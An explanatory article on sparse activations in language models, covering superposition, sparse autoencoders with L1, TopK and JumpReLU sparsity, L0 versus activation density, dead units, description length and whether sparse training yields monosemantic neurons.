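# Sparse Activations, Interpretability and Dead Units

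## What a sparse code is and how it is measured

A sparse code is a representation in which only a small share of the units is nonzero on any one input. Vision researchers worked with such codes in the 1990s. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals, adopted the idea because they expect a code with few active units to be easier to interpret. Many units in these codes, called dead units, are never active. They complicate both interpreting a sparse code and measuring how sparse it is.

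### Hidden activations and exact zeros

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden activation vector. Each coordinate of this vector is a unit.

Whether a unit is ever exactly zero depends on the function that produces it. A unit usually starts from a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, $z = w \cdot x + b$, its pre-activation. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then applies

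$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Pre-activations of −3, −0.01 and 2 become 0, 0 and 2. The weights divide the input space in two, and the unit outputs 0 everywhere on one side of the boundary. A more negative $b$ moves the boundary and enlarges that side. If the boundary moves far enough, the unit outputs 0 for every input that occurs in practice.

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block (also called an MLP), which processes each token separately. In its original form the feedforward block is two matrices with an activation function between them:

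$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}h + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The vector $h$ is wider than $x$, typically by a factor of three to five according to Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*. Its coordinates are the network's neurons. There is more reason to study them individually than the coordinates of $x$, because ReLU acts on each of them separately. One could rotate $x$ and undo the rotation in the next matrix, which would change the coordinates of $x$ but leave the network's output the same. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that something in the architecture, such as ReLU, singles out.

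ReLU networks become sparse in ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues tracked a small transformer with 162 million parameters during training. It used squared ReLU, which squares the output of ReLU and so leaves the zeros unchanged. About half of the model's feedforward activations were zero at the start, and the share rose quickly to about 82%. In Nemotron-H 8B, a fully trained Nvidia model with the same activation function, they measured an average of 92.7% zeros.

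Nemotron is an exception, though. Most current models use smooth activation functions inside a gated block, which Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, write as

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_d\big((W_u x) \odot \sigma(W_g x)\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so each neuron's value is a product of two numbers, and $\sigma$ is usually SiLU or GELU. The version with SiLU, called SwiGLU, is the most widely adopted, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Negative inputs therefore give small but nonzero outputs, such as about −0.27 for an input of −1 and about −0.03 for an input of −5.

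*ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) puts these functions into one family, $f(x) = x \cdot \sigma(\beta x)$, where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives SiLU, $\beta = 1.7$ is close to GELU, and as $\beta$ grows the curve approaches ReLU. The paper compares the functions by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch with each one on 100 billion tokens. Performance was very similar, while sparsity rose as the function approached ReLU. So exact zeros are scarce in today's models largely because of the choice of activation function, and their scarcity is weak evidence of how much of the vector matters.

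For models with smooth activation functions, researchers have to choose a cut-off for counting an activation as inactive. Szatkowski and colleagues use a rule they call top-p, which keeps the largest entries by absolute value until they add up to a fraction $p$ of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, the absolute values in the vector (4, −3, 2, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2) sum to 10, so with $p = 0.9$ the rule keeps the first three entries and the other three count as inactive. They then look for the highest sparsity at which a model retains at least 99% of its original performance. This definition is sensible for their purpose, but it makes "inactive" depend on the other entries in the vector. The 0.5 is set to zero here but could be kept in a vector whose other entries were smaller. Any figure for sparsity in a SwiGLU model, and any count of its dead neurons, depends on such a rule.

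### Several features in too few dimensions

A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". A monosemantic unit responds to one describable feature, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one polysemantic neuron in a small language model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

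One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A plane is enough to show how this works. Suppose that a layer has two units and must store three features, and that it assigns them three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

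If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Reading the features back by taking the dot product of this vector with each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, a false signal from features that share the space. A ReLU on the readout removes them and leaves the correct values, (1, 0, 0).

When features 1 and 2 are present together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readout after ReLU is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the right features are recovered at half their strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel to give (0, 0), and nothing can be recovered. The scheme works only if the features rarely occur together.

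Individual units are a poor guide to the features. The first coordinate is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two, so it responds to all three, and someone who studied that unit alone would find it polysemantic.

The triangle is one of the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in small trained networks. Their model compresses a vector of artificial features $x$ to $h = Wx$ and reconstructs it as $\text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$. With five features of unequal importance in $x$ and two dimensions in $h$, the arrangement depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

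They also define how much of a dimension each feature gets. For a feature with direction $W_i$, with $\hat{W}_i$ the same direction scaled to length 1,

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

In the triangle, this is $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$ for each feature, and the three values sum to 2, the number of dimensions available.

Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how far these results generalise to real networks. Superposition, which describes how features share a space, is also often confused with polysemanticity, which describes what one unit responds to. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) claims only that superposition may cause some of the polysemantic neurons observed in practice.

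### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap in this way, one way to pull them apart is to rewrite each activation vector in a larger space, with enough units for every feature to have its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on the activations of a model they have already trained. It takes a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, computes a code $z$ with $n$ coordinates, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from the code:

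$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The first equation is the encoder, whose nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most coordinates of $z$, called latents, to zero. The second is the decoder. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Each latent corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the model's activation space. Together, the columns form the dictionary.

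A suitable dictionary for the plane above has $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ as its columns. If the encoder uses the same three directions and no biases, it maps the vector (1, 0) to the code (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly. The autoencoder thus represents with three monosemantic latents what the original layer represented with two polysemantic units. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the decoder returns a vector half as long as the original, and the loss is 0.25.

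Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Many papers call the latents "features", which is awkward because researchers still have to establish whether a given latent tracks a feature of the input. It is also not settled whether a dictionary is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

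Training a wide autoencoder only to reconstruct its input doesn't push it toward a sparse code, so sparsity must be enforced, usually in one of three ways.

The older method takes ReLU as the nonlinearity and adds an L1 penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The L1 penalty penalizes the size of activations, although the aim is to limit their number. As a side effect, it shrinks them, as a case with one latent shows. If the input is $a$ times the latent's direction (of length 1), the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the best choice is $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature present at strength 1 gets an activation of 0.8, and one present at strength 0.15 gets zero. Gao and colleagues name this shrinkage as one drawback of L1. Another is that researchers can't set the number of active latents directly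 and have to adjust $\lambda$ by trial and error.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted instead, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the others to zero. This removes the need for the penalty, so the loss is just reconstruction error. Exactly $k$ latents are active unless fewer than $k$ pre-activations are positive, which rarely happens. The drawback is that a simple input gets as many latents as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this rule by keeping the largest $B \times k$ activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so some inputs use more than $k$ latents and others fewer.

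JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. Pre-activations above the threshold pass through unchanged and all others become zero, so the function jumps from 0 to $\theta_i$ at the threshold. Training adjusts the thresholds and weights together, with a penalty on the number of active latents. A slight change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same, so the penalty usually gives gradient descent no signal for adjusting the threshold. The method therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope for pre-activations in a narrow band around the threshold.

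The resulting count can differ from its target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an experiment that added noise before the threshold. A JumpReLU autoencoder with a target of 256 active latents ended up with 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, while the count stayed fixed with TopK.

Suppose four latents have pre-activations 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −1.2. ReLU leaves the first three active. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 3.0 and 0.9. JumpReLU with thresholds 0.5, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5 keeps 3.0 and 0.4, but drops the larger 0.9 because that latent's threshold is 1.0.

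### L0 and activation density

Two easily confused measures describe how sparse a code is. L0 is the number of units that are nonzero on one input, usually averaged over many inputs. Activation density is the fraction of inputs on which a single unit is nonzero. Bricken and colleagues call this feature density and compute it over tokens.

Here is a code with four units, evaluated on five inputs.

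| Unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Activation density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/5 = 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

L0 is the number of nonzero cells in an input's column, and density is the fraction of cells in a unit's row that are nonzero. The average L0 is 6/5 = 1.2, and the four densities also add up to 1.2. These two values are always equal because both are the total number of nonzero cells divided by the number of inputs.

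Average L0 does not show how activity is distributed across units. If A fired on every input, B on one input in five and the other two units never, the average L0 would still be 1.2. Similarly, the figure of 92.7% zeros in Nemotron-H would fit a network whose neurons each fire on about 7% of tokens, or one in which about 7% of the neurons always fire and the rest never do. Telling these cases apart requires the densities of the individual neurons.

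Unit D is dead because it is never nonzero on the data examined. A, B and C are live. Five inputs are too few to conclude much about D, and a claim that a unit is dead means little without the sample size. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Samples this large can be necessary because some latents in real dictionaries fire very rarely. In one dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired on roughly one token in 100,000, almost all of them interpretable, and another cluster that fired on roughly one in 10 million, almost none of which they could interpret.

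D adds nothing to L0, but including it makes the code look sparser by raising the share of zero cells in the table from 60% (9 of 15) to 70% (14 of 20). In some codes, most units never fire, like D. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same autoencoder configuration on two models and found that almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, while over 70% were dead on the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. Does sparsity make the units that do fire readable, and how does it affect a sparse code if many of its units never fire?

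## Why sparse activations should be easier to read

The case for sparse codes rests on four claims. The first is true almost by definition: a code with few active units gives a short account of each input. The second and third are empirical assumptions. One is that a unit which rarely fires has a narrow firing condition, so a single description can cover it. The other is that the causes behind natural data are sparse, which would give a sparse code a chance of matching them. The fourth is a theorem that, under certain conditions, one can recover many features from few dimensions if only a few of the features are present at a time.

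### Few active units and rare firing

One way to explain a hidden activation vector is to list its active units and what each one responds to. If 32 of 16,384 units are active, the list has 32 entries. But the explanation is short only if each entry is short too. A polysemantic unit that responds to four unrelated features needs four descriptions, and its activation alone doesn't show which of the four is present.

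Rare firing also follows partly from arithmetic. The units' densities add up to the average L0, so the average density here is 32/16,384, or about 0.2%, though individual units can fire far more often. Rarely firing units don't guarantee a sparse code. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, give the counterexample of perfectly correlated units. If a code's 100 units all fire on the same 1% of inputs, the average L0 is 1, but each of those inputs activates all 100.

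A unit can fire rarely without having a narrow firing condition. The usual reason for expecting a narrow one is competition between units. When two units have overlapping directions and activity is penalized, using only the unit that fits the input better incurs a smaller penalty than using both. Each unit then responds to the inputs it fits best and stops responding to marginal ones. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) describes this effect as making each unit more "choosy" about what it responds to. Competition makes narrow units likely but doesn't guarantee them.

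Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) made an early version of the argument for artificial networks in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*. They reasoned that almost any change to the input of a dense representation alters most of its entries, so the factors that explain the data are entangled. If a representation is sparse and also robust to small changes, roughly the same units stay active when the input changes slightly. Sparsity alone does not ensure this, because a sparse code could in principle replace all its active units when one word changes. Glorot et al. also pointed out that a ReLU network is linear as long as the set of active neurons stays the same, which makes its computation on a given input easier to analyse.

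Their experiments measured how sparsity affects accuracy and did not test whether sparse activations are easier for people to read. They trained 200 networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, with L1 penalties of different strengths on the activations. Accuracy did not suffer until about 85% of the activations were zero. They warned that forcing too much sparsity may hurt accuracy because it reduces the model's effective capacity.

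### Sparse causes in images and text

A photograph may have millions of pixels but show only a few objects. Foldiak and Endres suggest that this may be why looking for sparse components works, because the components found have a chance of being the causes of the data, such as the objects in the photograph. On this view, sparsity is a heuristic, not a goal, and how well it works depends on the data.

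The best-known test comes from vision research. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of basis functions, $I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i \phi_i(x,y)$. These functions play the part of a dictionary, and the coefficients $a_i$ are the code. The algorithm minimises

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

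where $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ is a function that makes it costly to spread activity over many coefficients. One of the functions that they tried was $|x|$, which gives the L1 penalty later used in sparse autoencoders. The main difference is that their method has no encoder. It searches for the best coefficients separately for each patch and then adjusts the basis functions a little.

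They first ran it on artificial images built from known sparse components, such as single pixels or striped gratings, and the learned basis functions matched the components even when the components overlapped. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs taken in the American northwest. Most of the functions resembled short edges, each at a particular position, orientation and scale, much like the stimuli that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Principal components analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of maximum variance and ignores sparsity, produces patterns that extend across the whole patch, and most of them don't resemble the stimuli that drive any known cortical cell.

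The penalty imposes some sparsity on any data, even before the algorithm has learned anything. With random basis functions and the same penalty as in training, the coefficients had an entropy of 4.6 bits and a kurtosis of 7.0, where a high kurtosis means that most values lie near zero and a few are large. After training, the entropy fell to 4.0 bits and the kurtosis rose to 20. This improvement over random functions is better evidence than the final code's sparsity that natural images have sparse structure. Olshausen and Field presented that structure as a conjecture.

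*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examines codes with more basis functions than the input has effective dimensions, as is usual in sparse autoencoders. The functions then overlap, and the sparsity penalty limits the code to those needed for a given image. However, in *Sparse coding in practice*, Chennubhotla and Jepson report a negative experience using sparse coding to extract structure at several scales from images of faces and of a gesturing hand.

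The corresponding assumption for language models is that the features they represent are sparse. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows that superposition can help a model if features are sparse, but it can't settle whether language models' features are, because Elhage and colleagues chose the sparsity of their artificial features. Bricken and colleagues concede that researchers have a limited understanding of the features in language models, but think the known examples suggest that they are very sparse. For instance, text in Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens on which they trained their model.

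Many topics, names and languages are probably like this, but some properties are not. "This text is in English" is true of most tokens in a mostly English corpus, so a code must represent it either with one unit that is active almost everywhere or with many units that are each active under a rarer condition. A penalty on activity favours using many units, whether or not the model itself represents English as one property.

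### When sparsity makes recovery possible

A sparse autoencoder computes a long code from a shorter vector. Without further information, this problem has no unique answer. In the earlier example, the three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart and sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the vector unchanged. The codes (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (2, 1, 1) therefore all produce the vector (1, 0). If we also know that at most one feature is present, (1, 0, 0) is the only possible code.

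This is the idea behind compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Suppose that at most $k$ features are present at once. The vector then determines the code if every set of $2k$ directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a combination of the others. If two different codes with at most $k$ active units each gave the same vector, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and would give the zero vector, which is impossible if the directions are independent.

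Any two of the three directions in the plane are independent, so recovery works for $k = 1$. For $k = 2$, the condition requires four independent directions, which a plane can't contain. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), which is exactly −1 times the third direction. The sparsest code is then (0, 0, −1), which is wrong. In this case, ruling out negative activations, as ReLU does, would leave (1, 1, 0) as the sparsest code.

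The dictionary can be large, provided that few features occur together and their directions don't overlap too much. Because real activations contain noise, the directions should be close to perpendicular, not just independent. Elhage and colleagues note that a space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For directions chosen at random, the number of dimensions needed to recover the features grows roughly in proportion to $k \log(n/k)$, where $k$ is the number of features present at once and $n$ is the size of the dictionary. Doubling $k$ therefore nearly doubles the number of dimensions needed, while doubling $n$ increases it only a little.

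This theorem assumes the dictionary is known, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Even a unique sparsest code may be very hard to find. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. An SAE's encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity.

Bricken and colleagues regard this weakness as partly an advantage. The language model can't solve an NP-hard problem in one layer either, so a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself can't access. This is a reasonable argument for using a weak encoder to study a model, but doing so gives up the theorem's guarantee. Even with the guarantee, the theorem would only establish that a code is unique, not that people can understand its units.

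### Description length

One can make the idea of a short account precise by counting bits. Naming one unit out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. Naming 32 units one after another would take 448 bits, but their order carries no information, which saves $\log_2(32!)$, or about 118 bits. The exact count is the logarithm of the number of possible sets:

$$\log_2 \binom{16384}{32} \approx 330 \text{ bits}.$$

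If half of the units were active, identifying them would take about 16,377 bits, almost one bit for every unit in the code. When only 32 are active, identifying them takes about 330 bits, and their values add 224 bits at 7 bits each, for a total of about 554.

Dead units affect this count only slightly. If half of the 16,384 units never fire and the reader knows which ones, naming the 32 active units takes about 298 bits instead of 330, which is one bit less per active unit.

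Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, build a criterion for choosing sparse autoencoders on this kind of count. They imagine sending activation vectors to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a code for each vector, and the description length is the total number of bits. Among autoencoders that reconstruct the activations equally well, they recommend the one with the shortest description, not the one with the lowest L0. For a dictionary of $D$ latents and $B$ bits per active value, they bound the length of one code by roughly

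$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

This bound leaves out the saving from order. It still captures the trade-off, because lowering L0 while reconstructing the activations equally well usually requires a larger $D$.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an open-source SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an average L0 of 65. At 7 bits per value, encoding a token with the SAE takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the 768 coordinates of the original vector at the same precision. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that one latent is active at a time. They calculate 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits.

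The SAE still has the shortest description, although the comparison favours it because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives are exact. The comparison also favours the one-latent code by leaving out the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues omit the decoder because, they argue, its description length is fixed while the number of codes grows with the data. That is reasonable for 25,000 latents, but not for a dictionary with more entries than anyone could ever send.

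They then trained SAEs of different widths on MNIST, all to the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits that could belong to almost any digit. Very wide dictionaries with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description lay between these extremes, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Minimising L0 alone would have led toward the memorised digits. They also noticed that description length and the number of dead latents began to increase at about the same width, but did not test this systematically.

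Two toy cases show how a lower L0 can come with a longer description. In the first, properties A and B can occur together. An SAE can learn one latent for each property, or it can learn three mutually exclusive latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second dictionary always has the lower L0, because it uses one latent instead of two when A and B occur together. Suppose that A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, and that a latent's description length is the entropy of whether it fires.

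| A and B occur together on | Latents | Average L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | A only, B only, both | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The extra latent lowers L0 whether A and B are independent or usually occur together. It lengthens the description in the first case but shortens it in the second, where there is an argument for treating the combination as a feature of its own. The difference matters because larger dictionaries often split a feature into finer ones, sometimes without any gain in understanding. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a dictionary with dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts.

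The other case concerns a category and its subcategory. A standard SAE that minimises L0 uses one latent for birds and another for all other animals, and the two never fire together. A nested code instead has a latent for "animal" and another for "bird" that can fire only if "animal" does. If 20% of inputs involve an animal and half of those involve a bird, the nested code raises the average L0 from 0.2 to 0.3 but lowers the description length from 0.94 to 0.92 bits. The saving is small here, but the nested code is never longer. It also has a latent for animals in general, which the sparser code lacks.

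Description length is not always a reliable guide to readability. Bricken and colleagues earlier found that a related measure, the total information of the autoencoder and the data, did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were. A run with an L0 in the hundreds could score better than a sparser one because it reconstructed the activations better. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the reconstruction error fixed. But their evidence that the shortest description is also the most readable comes from handwritten digits and their own inspection of the latents, so it is weak support for a claim about language models.

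### Reading each latent separately

A compressed file is short and unreadable. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity: the explanation of a whole code should be approximately the sum of the explanations of its parts,

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

If understanding one latent required knowing the values of the others, a reader of a dictionary with 16,384 latents would have to consider about 134 million pairs, and far more combinations of three or four. Being able to understand each latent separately is similar to what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, which they consider the most important property a representation can have for their purposes. Without it, one would have to understand the whole space of activations at once.

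According to Ayonrinde and colleagues, any linear decoder satisfies the requirement, because each active latent adds its own vector to the output regardless of the others. This is true of vectors, but readers want explanations in words, which need not add up in the same way. Their example, "big" plus "blue" plus "bouncy" plus "ball", works well, but "toy" plus "gun" works less well because a toy gun is not a gun. A linear decoder therefore keeps the latents' contributions to the reconstruction separate, but we still have to check whether their meanings are separate too.

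### What rare firing leaves open

Sparsity does not guarantee that the inputs on which a unit fires have anything in common. Foldiak and Endres point out that one could assign sparse codewords to items at random. Suppose a program gives every distinct input its own random set of 32 units out of 16,384. L0 is exactly 32, naming the active units takes 330 bits, and the average density is 0.2%. Over a million distinct inputs, each unit fires about 1,950 times, and no description of those inputs would be shorter than a list of them.

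A sparse autoencoder can't learn quite such a code, because its decoder adds the same direction every time a latent fires. The inputs that activate a latent therefore usually have something in common in the model's activations, but this common component need not correspond to one property a person could describe. A latent with a density of 0.2% may respond to a single property found in 0.2% of tokens, or to twenty unrelated properties each found in 0.01%. It adds the same amount to L0 in either case. Bricken and colleagues found that individual neurons could be polysemantic even in models trained so that only one neuron was active at a time.

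## Whether training a network to be sparse makes its neurons readable

Sparse activity alone does not guarantee monosemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues found that neurons could still be polysemantic even in models trained with one-hot activations, where only one neuron is active at a time. They had expected sparse training to make neurons readable but greatly reduce performance, which they would have accepted for research. They eventually judged the approach "fundamentally non-viable" and turned to sparse autoencoders.

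One-hot activations rule out superposition, because a layer with one active neuron can't combine neurons into overlapping directions. But that neuron can still fire for several features, so the rest of the network can't reliably determine which one is present.

### Why a lone active neuron can stand for several features

Bricken and colleagues explain the result with a toy model. Text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by its own token, a, b, c or d. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Its loss is the cross-entropy used to train language models, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token.

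Suppose the neuron fires only on A. When it fires, the model predicts token a with certainty and the loss is 0. On the other three quarters of the text, the model can only spread its prediction evenly over b, c and d, so the loss is $\ln 3$. If the neuron fires on both A and B instead, the model always has two tokens to choose from, and the loss is always $\ln 2$.

| The neuron fires on | Prediction when it fires | Prediction when it is silent | Average loss |
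|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | a, b, c or d | $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ |
| A | a | b, c or d | $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ |
| A and B | a or b | c or d | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ |

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it. In this model, the neuron reduces the loss by exactly the entropy of its firing, which is highest when it fires half the time.

Capping how often a neuron fires does not remove the incentive for it to fire on several unrelated features. If there are 1,000 equally common features, each with a different next token, a neuron that may fire on at most 1% of the text can cover ten of them. Firing on one feature reduces the loss by about 0.008, while firing on ten unrelated features reduces it by about 0.056, seven times as much. The cap limits how many features the neuron covers, but covering as many as the cap allows still reduces the loss the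 most.

The result depends on how common the features are. If A makes up half of the text and the other three features a sixth each, a neuron that fires on A alone gives a loss of 0.55 and one that fires on A and B gives a loss of 0.61, so the monosemantic neuron is better. This exception helps little with the rare features that sparse codes are supposed to capture.

It also depends on having too few neurons. With four neurons, exactly one of which fires at a time, each feature can have its own neuron and the loss falls to zero, but with three, two features have to share. Bricken and colleagues argue that the same trade-off arises in any layer so sparse that only one neuron is active at a time, because one can always look at the cases where that neuron fires. This holds if the text has more useful features than the layer has neurons, which seems likely for ordinary text but is an assumption.

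The loss function matters too. Suppose the same model minimised squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Firing on A alone gives no error on A and an error of $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 2/3$ on everything else, for an average of 1/2. Firing on A and B gives an error of $(1/2)^2 + (1/2)^2 = 1/2$ every time, so the two neurons tie. If errors on token a count double, the monosemantic neuron has the lower average error, 0.5 against 0.625. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' remark that squared error can be equal for the two solutions or lower for the monosemantic one. This particular argument therefore applies to language models, which train on cross-entropy, but not to sparse autoencoders, which minimise squared error.

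### A case where sparse training finds the right concepts

The toy model suggests that sparse training should work when a network has enough units and its task requires telling all the concepts apart. Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama (2023), in *SPARLING*, tested roughly this case. In one of their tasks, the input is a noisy 100-by-100 image with three to six digits in a circle, and the network must output the digits in counterclockwise order, starting with the smallest. It never receives labels for where the digits are or what they look like.

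The network has a middle layer with ten channels, each of which can fire at any position in the image. The layer computes $\text{ReLU}(z - t)$ and adjusts the threshold $t$ during training to keep a chosen share of the activations nonzero. Training got stuck when this share was very low from the start, so it began higher and was cut by a quarter each time validation accuracy passed a target. An image has 4.5 digits on average and the layer has 100,000 positions where a unit could fire, so a perfect code, with one activation per digit, would have 0.0045% of its activations nonzero.

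At about that density, the channels matched the digits. Three kinds of error each averaged below 10%: firing where there is no digit, missing a digit, and confusing digits by using one channel for two of them. When the team replaced one digit's activations in the layer with another's, the output changed as expected in 99.3% of cases. A task with spoken digits gave similar results.

Confusion between digits is a form of polysemanticity, and it depended strongly on sparsity, often being much higher when the density was only two or three times the final value. A density of 0.01% is still extremely sparse by the standards of most neural networks, so even a very sparse network may not be sparse enough to prevent this confusion. Enforcing this sparsity also raised the error on the task itself. Gupta and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by freezing the digit detector, removing the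 bottleneck and retraining the rest of the network.

They also prove that, in such cases, if the layer has the same density as the true concepts and the network's error on the task is below $\varepsilon$, then its error on the concepts is below $k\varepsilon$, where the constant $k$ grows with the square of the number of concept types. The theorem assumes that the concepts are local and don't crowd each other, that they contain all the information needed for the output, and that changing one of them changes the output often enough.

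The last assumption mattered in practice. When the task was to transcribe images of formulas, the network missed many fraction bars, parentheses and plus signs because it could work out the formula without them. On a biological task that violated the assumptions, predicting where cells splice RNA, the method did better than chance but couldn't identify the concepts precisely.

These assumptions fit natural language poorly. Nobody knows how many features a language model needs, and most features make little difference to most next tokens. The result shows that sparse training can produce monosemantic units under conditions that the one-hot experiments probably didn't meet, so the two don't conflict.

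### Built-in sparsity in language models before 2025

Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) was an early attempt to make neurons more readable by changing the activation function. Its function, SoLU, multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax weight, so that large values suppress small ones. Pre-activations of 3, 1 and 0 become about 2.53, 0.11 and 0. The middle neuron loses about nine tenths of its activation, but later weights can scale the remainder back up. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina do not regard such soft sparsity as a guarantee of monosemanticity, and they point out that the SoLU paper itself acknowledged that lower activations can mask polysemantic neurons without eliminating them.

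Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, went further and built sparse coding into the architecture. Their model, CRATE, replaces the feedforward block with two steps of a standard algorithm for L1-penalized sparse coding. For an input $z$ and a learned dictionary $D$, it computes

$$a_1 = \text{ReLU}\big(\eta D^T z - \eta\lambda\big), \qquad a_2 = \text{ReLU}\big(a_1 - \eta D^T(Da_1 - z) - \eta\lambda\big),$$

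and outputs $Da_2$. The first step compares the input with every direction in the dictionary and subtracts a small threshold. The second step works out what the code has failed to reproduce so far and corrects for it, which makes neurons with overlapping directions compete. The entries of $a_2$ are the neurons.

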